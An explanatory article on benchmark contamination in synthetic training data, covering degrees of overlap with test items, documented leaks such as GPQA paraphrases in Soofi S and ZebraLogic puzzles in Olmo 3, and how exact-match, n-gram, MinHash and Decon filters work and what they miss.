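# Keeping Synthetic Training Tasks Separate from Benchmark Test Sets

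## What does it mean to keep generated training tasks separate from a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item is a question, puzzle or task, together with its answer or a checker (a program that decides whether a response is correct). For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems, has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024, *GSM-Symbolic*). The test questions are a held-out set, which means developers keep them out of training so that the score measures how a model does on questions it has not seen before. A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory, and its score is then poor evidence of how well it would solve new arithmetic problems.

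Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is produced by a program or model rather than by people. That program or model is called a generator. A generator is also called a teacher model if it is a language model whose outputs train another model. Many generators make tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's items, and the developer then reports the trained model's score on that benchmark. Separation means that the generated tasks contain no test items and nothing derived from them. It is difficult mostly because it's hard to decide what counts as derived. When generated tasks do contain test items or material derived from them, researchers call this leakage or contamination. Decontamination means searching for that material and removing it.

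### Why the tasks resemble the test

The resemblance is usually deliberate, and there are decent reasons for it. Good training tasks are scarce. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) deals with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks and a checker rewards the correct attempts. It argues that without generators, developers depend on expensive question-answer pairs from human writers or on text from the internet. Tasks are also scarce for agents, which are models that work through tools such as a computer's command line. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that in software engineering, tasks can be built from the bug reports and fixes in public code repositories. Ordinary command-line work leaves no such record.

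A generator can also supply the answer with each question, since a program that builds a puzzle can usually compute the solution. It lets the developer set the difficulty as well. Benchmarks need checkable answers too, so training tasks and test items tend to take similar forms. Generated tasks can also target a model's weaknesses. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial procurement whose developers studied its errors on a benchmark, IndustryBench, and used them to guide the next rounds of training data.

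### Three kinds of generator

The simplest generator is a program with random parameters. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) includes a template in which a person sees a large sea animal with several remoras attached, and the solver must calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the animal's. The program picks one of ten names for the person, chooses a dolphin, a whale or a shark, draws the numbers from set ranges and computes the answer by formula. Stojanovski and colleagues built a library of more than 100 such generators, covering algebra, graphs, logic and games. Some of their parameters control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others change only the style, such as variable names and number formats, so tasks that differ only in these parameters are really the same task.

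A teacher model writes new tasks from seed texts. *TinyGSM* (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo a problem from GSM8K and asked for ten similar ones, with different language, more steps and, optionally, a new story and new quantities. Newer systems give the teacher more structure. In *Autodata* (2026), several agents write candidate questions in parallel, each using example questions as a guide to difficulty and format.

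The third kind is a pipeline that builds whole environments for agents. Shen and colleagues start from material such as a question on a computing help forum and its accepted answer. One agent turns the pair into a draft task. Another writes the instruction, a container (a self-contained computer system for the agent to work in), a solution script and a set of tests. The pipeline keeps the task only if every test fails in the untouched container and passes after the solution script runs. The pipeline produced 4,567 environments, including those it made by modifying earlier ones.

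Shen and colleagues then trained models on the environments and scored them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The share of tasks that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved at the first attempt rose from 40% to 43%. That is a gain of three percentage points, or 7.5% relative to the initial 40%. Researchers in this field usually report gains in percentage points, and confusing the two measures can make a small effect look large.

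A single dataset can mix these kinds of generation. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates and a program filled them in to make about 7.47 million problems. Pipelines also differ in how closely their starting point resembles a benchmark. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports a survey of common professional tasks and thousands of environments built around them, whereas *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a generator designed to produce complete tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. That generator checks each new task for overlap before the task enters the training pool.

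### The ladder of overlap

Overlap comes in degrees, which a single word problem can illustrate. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a GSM8K test item about a woman named Janet who sells duck eggs. The table starts with a shortened version of that item, and each later example is less similar to it.

| Rung | What the training data contains | Answer |
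|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest for $2 each. What does she earn a day? | $18 |
| Near-duplicate | Janet's ducks lay sixteen eggs daily. She eats 3, bakes 4 into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn per day? | $18 |
| Semantic duplicate | A farmer charges $2 for a duck egg. Her flock gives her 16 every morning, but three become breakfast and four go into muffins. What are her daily takings? | $18 |
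| Same template, new values | Omar's hens lay 25 eggs a day. He eats two, bakes five into cakes and sells the rest for $3 each. What does he earn a day? | $54 |
| Same subject only | A cyclist rides 45 kilometres in three hours. How long do 75 kilometres take at that speed? | 5 hours |

An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate differs by small surface edits. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate as a training example that is worded differently from the test item, but where learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. In one of the paper's cases, a benchmark asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training corpus of the model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job with different names and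 a different method. A translation into Chinese, or from Python into Java, can also be a semantic duplicate.

A broad reading of the functional definition also covers the next rung, since a model that can solve Omar's problem has the skills to solve Janet's. The rungs are still worth distinguishing because the answer has changed, and a model that has only memorised "$54" will get Janet's problem wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They did this to test models, but a training generator could use the same method. Of the 25 models they tried in 2024, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, so changing the values mattered, at least for models of that generation.

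### Where agreement stops

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that researchers can all agree that test data does not belong in the training set. The agreement extends, in principle, to paraphrases. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that rephrased test items are contamination and that developers should remove them, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on a family of open models, uses the term for paraphrases, translations and other derived samples. Practice is less consistent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on another family of open models, describes a search of the training data for runs of eight consecutive words or word-pieces that also occur in a benchmark item. This search can miss a thorough paraphrase, which may not contain any such run.

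People disagree about whether training tasks contaminate a benchmark when they resemble its test questions less closely than a paraphrase would. The *K2-Horizon* developers count a match with GSM8K as contamination only if it is with the test questions, so the 7,473 training questions may stay. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) defines contamination much more broadly. Besides exact and semantic contamination, it includes a "domain-level" kind, in which the training data comes from approximately the same distribution as the test data, as with two random splits of one benchmark. By that standard, GSM8K's training questions contaminate its test questions, and so, plausibly, would questions from a generator that imitated them well.

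Whether it is fair to train a model on a benchmark's training questions depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If a GSM8K score is supposed to measure performance on unseen questions of the GSM8K type, training on those questions is fair, since a training split exists for that purpose. But if people read the score as a measure of general arithmetical reasoning, the same training gives a model an advantage that may not carry over to other arithmetic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take a middle position. They call any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training "training on the test task" and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it confounds comparisons between models that have done different amounts of it.

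Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more radical objection to strictness: perhaps developers should bring every common task into the training distribution. A model that does well only on familiar kinds of task would then be doing what its developers wanted. The researchers accept this point but ask developers who take this approach to say so. That seems right, because a score can accurately reflect a model's usefulness on familiar tasks but be misleading about unfamiliar ones, and leaderboard readers generally can't tell which kind of task a score reflects.

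The lowest level of overlap, where training texts resemble test items without duplicating them, causes little trouble. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on such texts, its scores did not improve substantially.

### Copying the items and aiming at the benchmark

The ladder describes data, whereas *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) names two cases that differ in what the developer has done. In benchleaking, the benchmark's own test examples enter training, whether as questions, reference answers or hidden tests. In benchmaxxing, the developer optimises towards the benchmark without using those examples, for example by synthesising similar ones, tuning the model to the answer format or guessing what a grader rewards.

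If a model writes out test items that weren't in its input, that suggests leaking, and the paper reports several models that do this. A high score that drops on fresh or slightly altered versions of the test suggests maxxing. Neither term clearly covers a paraphrased test item. If a teacher model rewords Janet's problem, the training data doesn't contain the test example verbatim, but it does contain everything that matters about it. Classing this as leaking makes more sense, because the content comes from the test item and a developer could in principle find and remove it.

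Removing test items from training data doesn't prevent benchmaxxing, which doesn't require any test items in the data. *IndustryLLM*'s developers, for example, deleted exact copies of IndustryBench items from the pools that fed their generators, and filtered the training corpora for runs of words shared with the benchmark. But they had used the model's errors on IndustryBench to guide what data they made, so they describe the benchmark as a "developmental diagnostic rather than a strictly blind testbed". In controlled experiments, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues found that synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself (*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*).

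### Close enough to teach, far enough to measure

A developer wants generated tasks that are close enough to the benchmark to teach the skill it tests, but different enough that the score still measures that skill. A model that practises only on problems about cyclists may never learn to subtract the eggs that somebody eats. But if it practises on a thousand versions of the problem about Janet's farm, it may learn to solve little besides that problem.

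*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents learn from experience, has to address this separation because it supplies both the training tasks and the test tasks. Each group of tasks has five of each, set in one shared business environment. According to the paper, if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure outright, improvement may only show that the agent reused a template. If the two sets are unrelated, a lack of improvement proves nothing about the agent, because it had nothing useful to learn from. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across the training tasks, recombines them in the test tasks, and specifies beforehand what should carry over and what changes. Most developers don't have this control over the test, and instead generate training tasks freely and filter them afterwards.

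Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is a clean training task that the filter flags as leaked. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different group theory questions with the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which are enough to set off a filter that looks for shared runs of words. False positives remove training data, often the data nearest to the skill in question. A false negative is a leaked task that the filter misses, which leaves the score inflated. For example, a search for shared ten-word runs missed Janet's problem after Yang and colleagues reworded it.

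This balance is hard to strike because leaked samples are rare. The *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* developers removed 20,671 samples from their post-training data, around 0.09% of it. If that was the true share of leaks, a filter that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the clean samples would throw away about eleven clean samples for every leaked one. The developers still could not safely have ignored so small a share, because the samples they removed matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6% of those they checked.

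## How do benchmark items get into generated data?

Generators work from existing material that may contain benchmark items, such as seed questions, a stock of puzzles or text that a teacher model memorized in training. In the documented cases, the contamination appears to have been accidental. Usually somebody trusted a label or assumed that a source was safe, and didn't compare its text with the benchmark.

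### A test set labelled as training data

In July 2026 a consortium of German research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open language model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In a late stage called annealing, the developers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model, and switched to their best data. That data included QA-base, a set of about 3.3 billion tokens that they intended to contain paraphrases of the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. The aim was to teach the model the format of tests without showing it the test questions, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), a news article that was later updated.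 Droste and colleagues compare QA-base to data that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 used.

The mistake concerned GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. GPQA has no training split. All its questions are in one split on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, and that split has the site's default label, "train". The program that assembled QA-base chose splits by name, so it took in the whole test, including GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which the consortium reported its score. QA-base therefore contained paraphrases of the test questions in English and in machine-translated German. The consortium had published the dataset, and people outside the project found the questions in it shortly after the release.

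The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout annealing and seen nothing odd. The GPQA-Diamond score climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This gain of 11.1 points looked normal because over the same stage the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the annealing data, and the developers shuffled the data evenly. The GPQA paraphrases would have appeared a few at a time over trillions of tokens, which probably explains why the score never jumped.

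Nobody knows how much of the 11.1 points came from the leak, because there was no second run without the GPQA items. Droste and colleagues conclude that, on a chart of scores over time, slow inflation of this kind looks the same as real improvement. The leak affected what people believed about the model. Before it was discovered, The Decoder's original article credited the consortium's data with a 9.6-point advantage on GPQA-Diamond over Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture.

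After the discovery, the consortium checked the loading code and data files for every part of QA-base. It found the same fault with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, three more evaluation-only benchmarks whose single published split is labeled "train" or "validation". The consortium hadn't used any of the three in its own evaluation, but it disclosed them so that nobody who tests Soofi S on them takes the scores as a measure of ability.

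It then made four corrections:

- It removed the English and German GPQA-Diamond scores from its report.
- It recalculated the average scores of all 16 models in its comparison without GPQA, and withdrew a group of held-out benchmarks that had included it. The ranking of the models didn't change.
- It released a new version of QA-base without the items from the four benchmarks, and documented the incident alongside the dataset and the model.
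- It changed its pipeline. The pipeline now checks each dataset against a list of permitted splits, which the developers take from the benchmark's original publication. It also searches the final training mixture for runs of words that occur in the evaluation suite.

The list of permitted splits would have kept GPQA out, but the word search might have missed it because QA-base consisted of paraphrases and more than half of it was in German. The corrections don't include retraining. Soofi S was trained on the paraphrased questions, so any future GPQA score for it will be as doubtful as the one the consortium withdrew.

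### A model that recites the test

A language model can also reproduce test items that were in its training data. Many benchmarks are on the public web, and developers train models on web text. A model asked for a school arithmetic problem may write out a benchmark problem it was trained on.

Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, searched for benchmark items in their own corpus of 159.6 million generated documents, most of them on science, mathematics and medicine. A teacher model, QwQ-32B, wrote multiple-choice questions from seed passages taken from the web, and a much smaller student model answered them. When the student was right, the teacher wrote a document explaining why each option was correct or incorrect. When the student was wrong or gave no clear answer, the teacher was given the student's whole response and wrote a document correcting it. Every document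 was meant to include the full question.

The search compared the wording of the documents with the researchers' evaluation benchmarks. The researchers inspected 190 matches with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and dismissed them as false. That left 17 contaminated documents, about one in nine million, which repeated questions from GSM8K and MMLU word for word. About 14 of them matched GSM8K questions, all from the training set, and the other three matched the MMLU test set. The researchers put the leaked share of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions at 0.19%.

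The same search found 313 contaminated documents among the 39.1 million in Cosmopedia-v2, another open corpus of generated text. This is about 75 times the other corpus's rate, and the documents cover 3.52% of GSM8K's training questions. The search found no GSM8K test questions in either corpus.

Vitabile and colleagues attribute the 17 cases to questions "echoed verbatim in model outputs during generation", which could mean outputs from the teacher or the student. The student seems at least as likely a source. All 17 were among the documents that correct a wrong or unclear answer, although these make up only 42% of the corpus. If the teacher had reproduced a well-known question while writing the quiz, the student would sometimes have answered it correctly, and the document would have gone into the other group. But if the student had finished its answer and then reproduced a memorized GSM8K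 problem, the result would have been the kind of muddled response that the pipeline sends for correction.

Seventeen documents are too few to have raised a score noticeably, but the true count could be higher because such a search can miss paraphrases. Yang and colleagues found paraphrases of benchmark items in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model.

### Training and test tasks from one pool

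Developers sometimes draw the training tasks and the test from the same collection. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several models to reason in Greek. One of their tests used 450 problems from a Greek version of ProofWriter, a logic dataset whose answers are true, false or unknown. Of these problems, 175 (38.9%) shared a 13-gram (13 consecutive words) with the training data. Their mathematics and commonsense tests had no such overlap.

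The researchers took both the logic test and part of the training data from the same ProofWriter pool. Their script checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this one because they assumed the pool was only for evaluation.

Removing the 175 problems changed individual models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points. Removing 175 of 450 problems at random would typically shift an accuracy of around 50% by about two points, so the smallest changes may be chance, but 22 points can't be. The unevenness of the changes is arguably worse than their size, because some models had apparently memorised much more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. A side experiment compared models trained only on reasoning examples with models that then had a second phase with ordinary conversations mixed in. The first group's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 5.3 on the cleaned benchmark, so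 the conclusion still held.

To repair this, the researchers had to remove 782 of the 1,326 problems in the full test pool. Some of those may have been false alarms, since logic problems written to a pattern can share 13 words without being the same problem.

Benchmark items can also get in through translation. The training data for some of the models paired each Greek question with its English original, so an English test item could have entered even if the Greek text was clean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore checked the English half of the data against their two English test sets in the same way and found no matches.

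They also found that a model can gain an advantage when its training data and the test share a source, even if no test item has leaked. To enlarge their mathematics test, they translated GSM8K questions into Greek with the same commercial model that had written the mathematical reasoning in their training data. On 250 questions translated by people, the original model scored 95.6% and a version trained on the Greek data scored 93.6%. On the machine-translated questions, the original model scored 90.7% and the trained version 95.3%, probably because training had accustomed it to the translator's style of Greek. A search for leaked items can't detect this advantage, because the questions are new to both models.

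The largest leak of exact copies among these cases involves ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, with solutions, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3. The dataset has about 169,000 prompts, so half of the benchmark made up only about 0.3% of it.

The Olmo 3 developers reported ZebraLogic scores for the model after each stage of its later training. It scored 18% after learning from example answers, 28.4% after learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles probably caused the last increase. The copies may well have caused much of it, but reinforcement learning might have brought some improvement anyway, because the score had already risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, and the researchers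 found no copies in that stage's data.

It isn't clear how the puzzles got there. Spiesberger and colleagues say that the Olmo team has since fixed the error, but they don't explain how it arose or what the fix was. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because a puzzle generator that happened to reproduce test puzzles would mostly have reproduced small ones, which have fewer possible versions. Larger puzzles were instead more likely to appear in the training data, which contained at least 70% of those with a grid of 4×4 or more. Somebody must have copied the puzzles, either from the benchmark or from a source that the benchmark also used, and perhaps left out some of the easier ones.

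The developers did have a suitable tool. Their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a search for benchmark text in the data for midtraining (a late part of pretraining) and for the long-document training that followed. They concentrated on those stages because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The same reasoning seems to apply to reinforcement learning, which comes later still. They removed text that matched any split of any benchmark in the evaluation suite, including training splits, because they used some of those as tests. With ZebraLogic on the list, a search of this kind should catch exact copies easily.

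### Old problems with new identifiers

Many datasets give each problem an identifier, and comparing identifiers is an easy way to check that the training and test sets don't overlap. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail. It studies autoformalization, which is translating a problem from ordinary language into formal logic that a program can solve. The researchers trained a model to judge whether a translation matches a reference version of the problem, and tested it on 950 translations of 197 problems.

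No identifier appeared in both the training and test data. But when the researchers removed superficial differences and compared the problem texts, they found that 298 of the 950 rows (31.4%) contained a problem the model had been trained on under another identifier.

The overlap had little effect on the score. The model's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.961 on all 950 rows and 0.955 on the 652 rows with unseen problems. Guessing would give 0.5. The effect was probably small partly because only the problems were repeated, and knowing a problem isn't enough to judge whether a particular translation of it is right. The same amount of overlap could inflate the score far more in GSM8K, where each question has one fixed answer.

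Even so, a difference of 0.006 can matter when the methods being compared have similar scores. Singh and colleagues trained their model further on deliberately flawed translations, which raised its score on the full test from 0.956 to 0.961. That gain is slightly smaller than the difference between scores on the full test and the clean rows.

The researchers published both scores, which lets readers judge the problem for themselves. But in the same section they call the training problems "strictly disjoint" from the test problems, when only the identifiers are disjoint and some of the same texts appear in both sets. Generated data is especially prone to this confusion because a generator can assign a new identifier to a task that repeats an old one.

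### Mistakes that come before the filter

In most of these cases, the error came before any similarity filter. The Soofi S developers accepted GPQA because of its label and had no reason to search for test questions in a dataset they thought contained only training questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a working filter but hadn't run it on the one source that needed it. Singh and colleagues had separated their data by identifier. A more sensitive filter is little use if a developer exempts the contaminated source from it, so the first thing to check is how each source was judged safe.

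In QVAC Genesis III, by contrast, the test questions appeared while the models were generating text, according to its developers. Checking the origin of the seeds wouldn't have revealed them, so somebody had to search the finished text. Developers therefore need to check a generator's output even when they are sure about its inputs.

All of these cases became known because developers either published their data or audited it themselves. Outsiders found the GPQA questions and the ZebraLogic puzzles in public datasets. The Decoder reports that members of the Soofi consortium cite the incident as evidence that their open approach works, and they have a point. But the known cases are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, since developers who keep their training data private could make the same mistakes without outsiders noticing.

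## How do text-matching filters work, and what do they miss?

A text-matching filter compares the wording of training data with the wording of test items. It needs no language model, so it can process billions of documents with little compute, and a person can check any match by reading the two passages. Whoever sets up the filter has to decide which differences in wording to ignore and how much shared wording counts as a leak, and most failures come from one of these decisions.

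### Exact matches

The simplest filter looks for identical texts after normalising them, which means removing differences that don't matter. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training corpus, gives a typical sequence. The filter converts equivalent Unicode characters to one standard form, changes everything to lower case, splits the text into tokens and drops common words such as "the" and "of".

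The program then runs each text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a good function, different texts practically never do. The program stores the codes of all the test items and looks up each training task's code among them, so it doesn't have to compare every task with every item.

Changing a single word in a document changes its hash. A hash of a whole document also can't reveal a test item inside it, so developers search for shorter pieces of text too. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character pieces from each test item, and searched the training data for any of them.

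### Shared runs of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A filter collects every n-gram in the test items, usually as hashes, and then looks for the same n-grams in each training document. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 in 2020, and 13 is still a common choice.

Filters that search for shorter n-grams take more edits to evade. Replacing every nth word of a test item leaves no n-gram intact, and for an item of L words that takes only L/n replacements, rounded down. For a 27-word question, it takes three replacements to evade an 8-gram search, two for a 13-gram search and one for a 20-gram search.

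Shorter windows catch more edited copies but also match more unrelated text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a compromise in which a shared 13-gram marks a text as contaminated unless it is on a list of common phrases, and a second step compares the overlap in 7-grams with set thresholds. The list includes answer options such as "a true true b false false c true false d false true", the kind of text that caused the false positive Yang and colleagues found in group theory questions.

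*MixtureVitae* handles stock phrases differently. It filters out exam instructions and similar boilerplate, then deletes from its index every 13-gram that also occurs in the benchmark's training split. This removes shared phrasing automatically, but it also removes any test question that repeats a training question, so the filter can no longer find that question.

### Any match, or a minimum share?

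The strictest rule removes a document if it shares even one n-gram with a test item. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, applied it to 686,000 textbooks that language models had written from retrieved web documents and other sources. The books were typically about 44,000 tokens long, and one shared 13-gram was enough to remove a whole book. The rule removed 579 books, which contained about 0.07% of the corpus's 32 billion tokens.

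A rule that sets a minimum share of matching text requires more evidence, but what it catches depends on whether the share is of the document or of the test item. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a language model that looks up runs of words in very large corpora, discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation data. This catches a file that consists almost entirely of test material but misses a web page that quotes one test question among ten paragraphs of discussion. Measuring the share of the *test item* that occurs in the document, which researchers call containment, would catch that page.

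Item length causes a further difficulty. *Hubble* (2025) describes models built to study memorisation. Their developers inserted chosen texts into the training data a known number of times, so they had to remove any other copies. They searched for the whole text if it had up to 40 tokens. For a longer text, they searched for pieces half its length, starting at every quarter, so an 80-token text gave three 40-token pieces starting at tokens 1, 21 and 41. Deleting every document that contained a very short test item would have removed too much training data, so they instead dropped the very short items that already occurred in the corpus. A developer who wants a score on a standard benchmark usually can't drop items without changing the benchmark.

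### MinHash

MinHash finds texts that are similar overall, even if they share no long run. It treats each text as a set of short pieces, such as all its three-word runs, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets, A and B. This is the number of pieces they have in common divided by the number of different pieces in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

To estimate J, the program applies a random hash function to every piece in a text and keeps only the smallest value. Each piece in the two texts' combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest value. The two texts' minimums match if both texts contain that piece, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions, so each text becomes a list of 100 numbers.

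Comparing every list with every other would still take too long. The program therefore cuts each list into b bands of r numbers and treats two texts as a candidate pair if all the numbers agree in at least one band. For texts with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability sʳ, so the chance of detecting the pair is:

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, MinHash catches 99.96% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. It catches 47% at 0.5, about 19% at 0.4 and under 1% at 0.2. Splitting the same 100 numbers into ten bands of ten catches only 68% of pairs at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.4. Programs often then compute the exact similarity of the candidate pairs, which removes false alarms but can't recover pairs that the bands missed.

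Jaccard similarity works best when the texts have similar lengths. If a 1,000-word document contains a 27-word test question word for word, the two share only 23 of 996 five-word runs. Their similarity is 0.02, so MinHash will practically never flag the pair. MinHash is better suited to comparing one generated task with one test item, or to finding repeats within a training set.

The result also depends on the size of the pieces being compared. Vitabile and colleagues ran MinHash on their generated corpus using 60-grams and found that fewer than 0.002% of the documents were near-duplicates. They took this as confirmation that the content was highly diverse, but two documents can explain the same problem in the same order without sharing any run of 60 tokens. The result mainly shows that the generator seldom repeated long passages.

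### One question through the filters

The table compares the shortened question about Janet's ducks with the versions given earlier and with a copy in which only the name has changed, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last two columns treat each text as a set of single words, which makes MinHash more likely to find a match, and use 20 bands of five hashes each.

| Training text | Longest shared run | Same hash? | Shared 13-gram? | Shared 8-gram? | Jaccard similarity | Chance that MinHash flags it |
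|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 27 words | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 100% |
| Copy with "Maria" for "Janet" | 26 words | No | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | Over 99.9% |
| Light edit ("sixteen eggs daily") | 6 words | No | No | No | 0.56 | 69% |
| Paraphrase ("A farmer charges $2") | 2 words | No | No | No | 0.25 | 2% |
| New values (Omar's hens) | 5 words | No | No | No | 0.50 | 47% |

Only MinHash catches the light edit, although any reader would recognise it as the same question. The other rules miss it largely because it swaps "16" for "sixteen" and "three" for "3". If the program also converts number words to digits, the longest shared run grows from 6 words to 11, so the 8-gram rule catches the edit but the 13-gram rule still misses it.

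MinHash is far more likely to flag the problem about Omar's hens, which is a different question with a different answer, than the paraphrase, which is Janet's question reworded. A threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also remove Omar's problem and many ordinary arithmetic problems about food. If MinHash compared three-word runs instead of single words, it would flag even the light edit only about once in a thousand times. As Spiesberger and colleagues point out, filters that match wording can't be relied on to catch semantic duplicates.

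### Decon, the filter behind Olmo 3

Some newer filters combine several weak signals. The Olmo 3 developers used a tool named Decon, which they have published. It works in stages, which *Olmo 3* sets out in an appendix:

1. Decon looks for an n-gram that the training document shares with a benchmark question. One hit is enough to start a cluster, which is a stretch of the document that may contain the question.
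2. It extends the cluster from that hit, counting further matches with the same question. It tolerates gaps, and drops the question after 11 misses.
3. It scores how much of the question it has found, giving rare n-grams more weight. A run such as "which of the following is" occurs in many test questions and counts for little. A run about a plano-convex lens counts for much more.
4. It applies a stricter rule to short texts, since a few matching words could easily be a coincidence.
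5. Only if the question scores high enough does Decon look for the answer nearby, and for the passage if the question comes with one.

Because the question comes first, a common answer such as "true" can't trigger a match on its own. Decon also tolerates gaps, so a changed word doesn't end the match as it would in a plain 13-gram search. But it still needs shared runs of words. A third-party Python version, *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, gives sample settings of five-token n-grams and a score threshold of 0.8. The light edit of Janet's question leaves only two of the 23 five-word runs intact.

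The documentation for *Decon*, software from the Allen Institute for AI (allenai), which develops Olmo, includes a sample run on 30 gigabytes of web text. Decon checked about 5.2 million documents in under four minutes and flagged 1,851, or 0.04%. One document contained a full test question about the focal length of a silvered lens, followed by answer options. The correct answer is a concave mirror with a focal length of 10 cm, but the excerpt offers only a convex and a concave mirror of 20 cm. The concave option is worded almost identically to the correct answer but gives the wrong focal length. A model trained on this page would have seen the question without necessarily learning the answer, which is hard to tell from an overlap score.

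### Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, describes three filters:

- The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from an evaluation. Anthropic uses it for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA.
- The second is for longer test items. It removes documents with more than a 40% overlap in 20-grams with any evaluation.
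- The third looks for canary strings, which are unique markers that some benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Terminal-Bench has one.

These rules seem best suited to web pages and files that reproduce large parts of a benchmark. Generated data often has one question per document, so a single copied MMLU question would not reach the limit of five. The 20-gram rule could catch it if Anthropic applied that rule to short items too, but changing one word in the middle of a 27-word question would prevent a match. Canary strings help even less, because a teacher model that rewrites a test item is unlikely to include the marker.

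After filtering, Anthropic's staff searched the training data by hand for fragments of the benchmarks. They found low contamination for many of them, including Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. But the data still contained rephrased questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. Anthropic attributes some of the misses to differences in formatting. In one test, the model's working ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it answered 237. That is the correct answer to the competition question, and the model had presumably memorised it.

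In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers readers to this description and warns that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on AIME 2025. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that Anthropic also filtered images for that model, using perceptual hashes, which change little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. Searches of the training corpus still found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. Anthropic left out the MMMU-Pro score because it couldn't tell how much the leak had affected the result.

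### How thresholds fail

A filter that compares very short runs of text can remove almost all the candidate training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small model that classifies messages to chatbots as safe or unsafe, mainly in Russian. An early version of the paper's filter compared runs of four characters and removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples. Four characters are often less than a word, and a few thousand test messages probably contain most of a language's common four-character sequences, so nearly any new message looks like a copy.

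The researchers switched to three-word runs and loosened the rules. Some stages of their pipeline removed any example with more than 50% overlap. The stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long, and flagged near matches for review. They had tried a stricter rule there, but it deleted too many harmless Russian examples. The training set deliberately pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, so the two share vocabulary. Training the model to tell them apart requires both.

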